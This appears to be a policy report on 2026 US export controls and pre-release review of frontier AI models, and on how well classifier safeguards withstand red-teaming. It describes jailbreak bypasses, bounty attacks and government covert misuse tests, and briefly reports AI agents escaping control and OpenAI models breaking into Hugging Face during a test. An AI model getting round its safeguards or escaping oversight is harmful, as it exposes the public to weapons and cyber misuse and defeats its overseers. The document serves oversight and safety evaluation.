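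The government's best reply is that a rival could obtain much of Fable's ability without seeing its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do it. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. These points seem close to decisive for foreigners inside the United States, where the Act requires a release of technology or source code.

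Under the third theory, a model's answers are the export. The Act defines technology to include information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. If the regulations control a type of hacking tool, working instructions for building it could be technology, and sending them to a user in another country would be an ordinary export. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. However, Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models and, as Mayer Brown notes, named no controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

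Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all foreign access needs a further justification. Rozenshtein thinks it would have to be preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not be relied on to block the dangerous answers. If the filters work, a foreign user receives nothing controlled, but if a simple prompt defeats them, any account might be used to obtain controlled information. The order's legality would then depend partly on a safety question that the two sides were disputing, namely how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

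### Published software and free speech

Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations did not cover Fable at all. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, published technology and software fall outside export control, and publication means making them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The Harvard essay describes this argument as plausible. Any paying customer could use Fable, but customers received only its answers and never had the software to pass on. The exclusion is a far better fit for a model whose weights anyone can download.

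Even so, the government cannot easily combine that reply with its access theory. If letting a customer use Fable counts as releasing the model, then Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. This argument does not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

Another exemption protects "informational materials", such as publications and films, from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions law. With some exceptions, section 4813(b) of ECRA also prohibits using that Act to control items that the IEEPA exemptions protect, and section 4817 repeats the prohibition for emerging technologies. This contradicts the Harvard essay, which describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's answer counts as informational material. The Treasury, which administers the sanctions, has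 read the exemption to cover works that already exist, and a model composes its answer on request. But a federal judge in Washington relied partly on the exemption in 2020 when he blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok.

The constitutional argument dates from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a program he had written as a graduate student, challenged the rule. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the rule was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no prompt route to a court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government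 relaxed the rules before any rehearing, so the decision is not binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Midwestern states where that appeals court sits. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate those functions if it has an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking* Mythos, treats the encryption disputes as settling that governments can control intangible code. The two cases settled less than that, since both courts thought some controls on code could violate the Constitution.

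Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text they had written, whereas Anthropic was selling a service, and it is unclear whose speech a model's answer would be. The company could claim the answers as the product of its own design choices. But in 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment, but Anthropic's American customers could claim a right to receive the answers. The government would reply that it never told the company to cut those customers off.

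If a court did treat the answers as speech, the *Bernstein* panel's objections would fit the June letter well, because Lutnick stated no criteria and set no deadline. The government would rely on *Junger* and argue that it was restricting a tool's ability to break into computers. That argument is reasonable for exploit code but weak for Fable's help with essays, which the order also denied to foreigners.

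Anthropic could also argue that the June order was retaliation, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its views. That claim would not depend on whether a model's output counts as speech. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the Defense Secretary celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other developers. This is some evidence of retaliation, but Amazon's finding gives the government an independent reason for acting.

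### What a court could review

People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that skip a required procedure. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts functions under ECRA from most of the APA, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. A plaintiff therefore cannot use the APA to argue that Lutnick had too little evidence or ignored the weaker models that could find the same flaws.

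Two kinds of court challenge remain. Courts will generally hear constitutional claims unless Congress has very clearly ruled them out. They will also hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but they apply a strict standard. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it refused to suspend the listing.

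A dispute over the meaning of "release" would probably not meet that standard, even if the government's reading is strained. Arguments based on the missing identification step in section 4817 or the prohibition on controlling informational materials are more likely to meet it. But the section 4817 argument would not defeat the military-intelligence ground, and the other argument depends on a generous view of whether a chatbot's output counts as informational material.

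One company, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order exceeded the authority ECRA grants. The Next Web (2026) adds that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court appears to have ruled on this use of the law, and the department can avoid a future ruling by withdrawing a letter before a judge reaches the merits.

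Congress has asked some of the questions a court might have asked. The bipartisan letter of 18 June contained twelve, including whether other available models had the same capability, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what criteria it would use to lift the requirement. Under Secretary Kessler answered a few of them when he testified in July. According to S&P Global, he said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, elsewhere in the department.

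Kessler justified the lack of an interagency review by saying that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The Act requires the Secretary to consult all three when establishing the process for such letters, but it does not expressly require their consent to each letter, so Kessler's answer may hold for the military-intelligence ground. His answer does not address section 4817, which explicitly makes identifying a technology an interagency process. The procedure he describes is also lopsided, because one department can restrict a model without the others' approval, while a licence application for that model goes to all four.

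### Turning a licence into a safety demand

Export licensing controls whether a particular item may go to a particular person or place, while a safety standard applies to the product no matter who uses it. Export law does not let the department stop an American in Ohio from using Fable to attack a hospital in Texas, because no export takes place.

ECRA allows conditions on licences, so Lutnick could have let Anthropic serve foreigners provided that Fable blocked a stated share of attack requests in a stated test. Anthropic would then have had an outcome-based obligation, at least for its foreign users, and a breach would have carried the Act's penalties. But an ordinary licence application was unlikely to succeed, because BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial, and the rule has no provision for better safeguards to overcome it.

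The demand came through negotiation instead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and it lost revenue every day the requirement stayed in force. It had no deadline to wait for and little prospect of a quick win in court. Any official who could lift the requirement could ask for almost anything in return, including changes that no statute allowed the official to order.

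The letters that ended the dispute contain some evidence of the bargain. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Axios reported, without giving details, that Anthropic's commitment in the same letter to work on protocols and standards also covered "releases". Four days later Lutnick announced on social media that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). ECRA does not require anyone to approve a model for release, and the president's order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing.

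This approach has advantages for officials. They obtained a repair in less than three weeks without having to write a technical standard first, which might have been wrong or already out of date when issued. The threat can also influence companies that never receive a letter. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers have now seen that the bureau can restrict a model's spread if they stay outside the voluntary process.

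Without a published threshold, Congress cannot check whether officials treat all developers equally. Officials can also enforce Anthropic's promises only by threatening to send another letter. The R Street Institute warns that any later administration could use the same threat against a company it finds inconvenient, without having to show harm.

### What an open power would need

Existing law offers a more regular route than a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in the regulations' existing holding category for new items. Every developer would then know the threshold. But the control would still apply only to exports and depend on treating access as an export. The government would need a new statute to set safety conditions for American users as well.

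Such a statute would first need a criterion for deciding which models to control. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it has a sensitive capability and controlling it because it adds materially to what adversaries can already do. The first test is much easier to administer and could cover nearly every frontier model. The second requires officials to know what rival models can do, but it spares companies from restrictions that achieve little. ECRA's general policy leans towards the second, stating that unilateral controls work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. Anthropic's point that an open Chinese model could find the same flaws is an argument of this kind. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei proposed a looser test, under which the government could block a model that presents "unacceptable risks" in light of an outside assessment.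 Unless that phrase were defined further, officials would have almost as much discretion as they had in June.

Evidence is less of an obstacle, because CAISI already tests frontier models. Hoefer complains that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to consequences. A statute could require the government to run the suspected jailbreak on comparable models and give the developer the results before a restriction becomes permanent. Secrecy need not prevent this, since ECRA already provides for giving security clearances to people responsible for export-control compliance.

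Notice is harder to reconcile with an emergency, because a developer needs to know what the problem is and have time to repair it, and a dangerous model can do damage during that time. A statute could allow an immediate suspension that lapses after a short period unless the government publishes its reasons and proves its case. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. A duty to publish would partly answer that objection, even if some of the evidence stayed classified.

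An appeal would need to be fast as well as available. ECRA gives a company a hearing on the record before it pays a civil fine, but not before an "is informed" letter cuts off its foreign market. A new law could let a judge examine the evidence, in private where necessary, and decide within days. Fable was offline for nineteen days, far less time than an ordinary lawsuit takes.

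## US government review of models before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to take part in voluntary pre-release review, in which the government examines a model before the developer offers it to the public. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Later that month, the White House restricted a second company's model with only a request. By November, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to make review compulsory.

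### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The review provisions of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cover only cyber capabilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

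The benchmark measures how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides which ones qualify after consulting other officials. The threshold only determines which models the government asks to see, so being covered does not mean a model has failed a test. Section 3 sets no standard for the safeguards around these models.

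Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. This is meant to give defenders a head start. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need access to covered models.

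Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it doesn't affect any powers officials have under other laws, such as the export-control powers behind the Fable 5 letter. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue for a breach of section 3(c).

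According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. The order also relies on existing budgets. A government system that stores sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

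The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Published hacking tasks could end up in training data and inflate later scores, and some may be dangerous in themselves. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and they don't depend on money from developers. The extra step would take time, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

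### GPT-5.6 and approval "customer by customer"

The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House asked the company to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners. Her source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", The Information reported.

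OpenAI announced the restriction on 26 June, a few hours before Anthropic announced the limited return of Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. OpenAI said that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It also acknowledged possible unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

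Under the executive order, developers and officials choose the early partners together. The administration went further with OpenAI and approved its customers one by one. Neither Gold nor AsiaOne mentions a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass before public release, so the request seems to have restricted access without requiring a safety result.

No one has identified a law that required OpenAI to comply with the request, but the company had strong reasons to agree. Its main rival's best public model had been offline for two weeks because of a letter that the Commerce Department could send without notice. OpenAI could see the risk of refusing even without a threat from officials. Gold reports that OpenAI accepted the limit as a path towards a public launch, and that companies were unsure which part of the government was in charge. Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long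 term model".

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill on frontier AI, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

### The law on informal pressure

The leading Supreme Court case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing regulatory violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to such groups. The Court unanimously held that this conduct, if it occurred as alleged, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but may not coerce a private company in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

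To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. For GPT-5.6, the evidence is strongest on regulatory power, because the government had just shown what it could do to a developer. OpenAI's public reluctance suggests that it felt some pressure. The wording of the request is not public, so it is unclear whether officials mentioned consequences.

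OpenAI would have to prove more than coercion. *Vullo* concerns the suppression of speech, and the NRA could argue that Vullo had targeted its advocacy. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is protected speech, or that the model's answers are, and the law on this is unsettled. It would also have to address the government's stated concern about cyberattacks, which is unrelated to anyone's opinions.

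Customers who wanted GPT-5.6 would also have trouble challenging the government's request in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who objected to government pressure on social media companies lost because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to harm them. OpenAI's statement that it limited the release at the administration's request would help customers show that the government caused their harm. But OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release, so a court might think it would have delayed wider access anyway.

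A lawsuit is also little use against a restriction that lasts thirteen days. The NRA sued Vullo in 2018, and in 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune from damages. The practical limit on informal pressure may therefore be a company's willingness to refuse, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has little reason to refuse.

### A finished framework and a voluntary accord

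The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to complete the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, they met the deadline and were discussing next steps. Participation remained voluntary. CBS News found on 10 September that the government had not published the framework.

In October the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners. A developer in talks with the NSA may know roughly where the threshold lies, but a water company that wants early access to a covered model has no published criteria for checking whether it qualifies.

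The administration made a broader request after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped control. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

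These are process commitments, so an auditor can confirm that a company has a board committee and follows its own controls whether or not its models are safe. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. It adds that developers can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them.

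### Who would do the testing?

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The executive order does not name the centre and gives its parent institute only a consulting role, although Kessler later described analysing models such as Fable as the centre's work.

The centre is very small for that job. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since been acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

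Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The reporting line would matter less if the centre published its test results, because outside researchers could then check whether its conclusions matched them.

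More funding alone would not solve the problem of how to test the newest systems. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, older methods check only whether the booking exists, so they miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

A bipartisan draft bill from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three years, ten times its current budget, and given it the formal approval from Congress that it lacks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that a law like this is "just words on paper" without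 federal workers to enforce it.

### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced a bill for mandatory review on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes how the bill, the American AI Security Act, would work.

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
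2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The developer can generally deploy the model only if it carries out the NSA's recommendations.
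5. If the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

The duties to provide access and information are process-based. The duty to carry out recommendations could be process-based or outcome-based, depending on what the NSA recommends. A recommendation to install a particular classifier would be process-based, while one to make sure that anonymous users cannot obtain working attack code would be outcome-based. MeriTalk mentions no pass rate or other numerical limit in the bill. Unless the Commerce Department's regulations set one, the NSA could in principle recommend guardrails that nobody can circumvent, which would give a statutory basis to the demand that officials reportedly made of Anthropic in June.

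Gottheimer's own description leaves the same room for discretion. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he says the government should test new models and tell developers either "This is OK" or "Make these changes".

A 2025 Senate bill, S.2938, was closer to a pure process duty. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would have barred anyone from deploying an advanced system without first complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme. Violations would have cost at least $1 million a day.

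The missed-deadline rule in Gottheimer's bill would allow a model to be released if the NSA did not finish reviewing it within 60 days. Without the rule, an understaffed agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by doing nothing. But the rule also limits the review to what the NSA can finish in 60 days, so a dangerous model would get through if the agency did not act in time.

### The argument over mandatory review

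Supporters say companies have shown they cannot be the only ones checking their models. In September ten House members from both parties wrote to the chamber's leaders about a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly a week. "We cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols," the members wrote, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They asked for legislation but did not single out Gottheimer's bill.

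Gottheimer adds that private testing firms have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace the government. An intelligence agency may know which attacks a hostile state is planning, and it can check whether a model would help with them. A compulsory review also covers developers that would refuse a voluntary one, possibly because they have something to hide.

Companies might also benefit from a statute. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that supports AI safety rules, told Gold that the Fable episode was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". With a statutory deadline, a developer would at least know how long it might have to wait, although GPT-5.6 went from restricted to public release in less than half the 30 days the bill allows for a first review.

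The Hugging Face breach is a weaker argument for this bill than it appears, because it happened during a company's own test, and a review before deployment might well have come too late. Fable 5 is also a problem for the bill's supporters, because government testing before launch did not prevent Amazon's bypass.

Opponents mostly object to the cost and delay. The executive order itself warns against "overly burdensome regulation". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt their companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

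Gottheimer's bill could delay releases considerably because substantial modifications trigger a new review. A developer that substantially modified its model every two months could spend the whole year under review if the NSA always used its extension. Delays also keep a model from people who would use it to repair software. Gottheimer replies that the bill "isn't about stopping AI", in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

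Anthropic objected in June that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and that objection also applies to mandatory review. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open models off government devices and out of software that agencies buy, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading those models.

The case for giving the government early access is much stronger than the case for making release depend on its recommendations. Officials need access to a model to assess it, and a month's access is a modest burden if reviewers protect the company's secrets. A veto is harder to defend while the standard for review is secret or unwritten, because neither the developer nor a court could tell whether a recommendation was reasonable.

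Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chose a different design for the Frontier Act, which they introduced in July. WLRN reports that the bill would require audits and assessments of developers, scaled to a company's revenue and resources, and let a new Commerce Department under secretary license independent organisations to carry out assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Most of the duties concern process, and the Secretary could use the emergency power before a product launch. That term would still need a definition, and a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's would probably not meet it.

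### What the next Congress could pass

Gottheimer's bill went to two House committees with weeks left in the session. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will expire and he would have to reintroduce it. On 17 November he named national security and critical infrastructure among the areas where the next Congress could legislate.

He will have more allies in the majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote.

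Democratic leaders in Congress have not settled who would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen on 1 December to remain Democratic leader. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

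A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow AI development, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but expects a veto to be very hard to override.

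He suggests putting funding for CAISI into bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Congress can also hold hearings without the president's consent and require company staff to answer under oath. Lawmakers could use the hearings to ask what OpenAI had to do before it could release GPT-5.6 to the public, and whether the NSA has designated any covered frontier models.

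## How well safeguards hold when tested

The most detailed public evidence on how well safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which tested its own filters on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. UK AISI has attacked the safeguards of several leading developers, and auditors working for the US Congress secretly tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. Each of these efforts got some harmful information out of a guarded model, but doing so took anywhere from ten minutes to dozens of hours of work.

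### How a classifier learns what to block

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on nearly every question. A trick that yields one answer is of little use to a novice who wants to make a weapon, because the novice needs help with many separate steps. The answers must also be detailed and correct, because a novice usually can't tell when one is wrong.

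The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include common medications and high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list and retrains the classifiers.

The researchers turn the list into training examples in four steps.

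1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions on the listed topics, then writes harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreaks to them, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
3. Another model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, which become further examples.
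4. The researchers add a large stock of harmless text to teach the classifiers what to leave alone.

They then train one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer as it appears, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

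### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants worked for about 4,700 hours, with a likely range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant got more than six.

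One participant appeared to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error, so a government that wants to check a safeguard has to test the finished product.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a second version from a smaller model, gave it rules about chemical weapons, and attacked it with automated tests that included unfamiliar jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that got through from 86 per cent to less than 5. Refusals of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing.

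These results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that was too strict to sell, while the modest refusal and computing figures come from its more practical successor. In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration of a practical version online and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four participants had gotten answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

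### A cheaper and stronger successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the first system and found more ways past it. Some of these attacks also made the model less intelligent, so it gives worse advice to someone trying to make a weapon. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 per cent right, but it scored 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. However, the drop in performance varied so much between attacks that the researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce it less.

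They first replaced the separate filters with a single classifier that reads an answer together with the request behind it, because some answers look harmless on their own. This increased the computation needed for filtering by 50 per cent, so they added a lighter classifier in front, which passes only suspicious conversations (about a tenth of the traffic) to the stronger one. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a "probe", a simple calculation on signals the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no computation.

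For each version, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions, and language models used checklists to grade how detailed the answers were. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to at least six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Computing used by the filters (separate filters = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
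|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a filter and the probe combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the best-established result. The final version's filters use less than a twenty-fifth of the computing that the separate filters did, so the 2025 system's 23.7 per cent overhead is out of date. A large developer would now struggle to argue that strong CBRN filters are too expensive to run.

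The table also shows fewer false positives on average. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final version flagged about one request in 2,000. Most of that traffic presumably had nothing to do with pathogens or toxic chemicals. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably get far more refusals than the average suggests.

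The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A rate calculated from one success is very uncertain. 198,000 attempts would have found no more than one vulnerability about 12 per cent of the time if the final version were as easy to beat as the separate filters, and nearly half the time if it were as easy to beat as the previous version. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

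Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the lack of a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours on the final version does not show that such experts would fail to find one.

The result also depends on what "universal" means. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions in a subject, but they report finding none because no attack got answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six, which is a majority. A law that banned releasing any model with a known universal jailbreak would allow this model if "universal" meant all eight questions, but would probably prohibit it if the word meant a majority.

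### What British government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on models released up to October of that year. The institute's staff posed as attackers, with the developers' cooperation, and found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

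Attacks that break safeguards did become harder to find. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later one's, about 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but had to invent a new attack for the later one, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer.

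The comparison covers only two models and one subject. It may also exaggerate how quickly the field improved, since the institute found that recent models from different developers varied widely in how long their safeguards held. And it measures only the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, other attackers can use it in minutes unless the developer has fixed the problem.

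The institute's result for "every system" describes 2025 and may no longer hold, since Anthropic says UK AISI was among the testers who found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Finding one in Fable 5 may take well over seven hours, but Amazon's narrower bypass shows that the model's safeguards could still fail.

### The covert tests for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. It then tried to misuse four of these systems without the developers' knowledge, so its investigators faced much the same safeguards as an ordinary criminal would.

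GAO released the study, report GAO-27-108814, on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked for it. The investigators tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). They randomly assigned two platforms to a plan for causing mass casualties with an explosive device, and two to a plan for causing economic harm by attacking the electrical grid.

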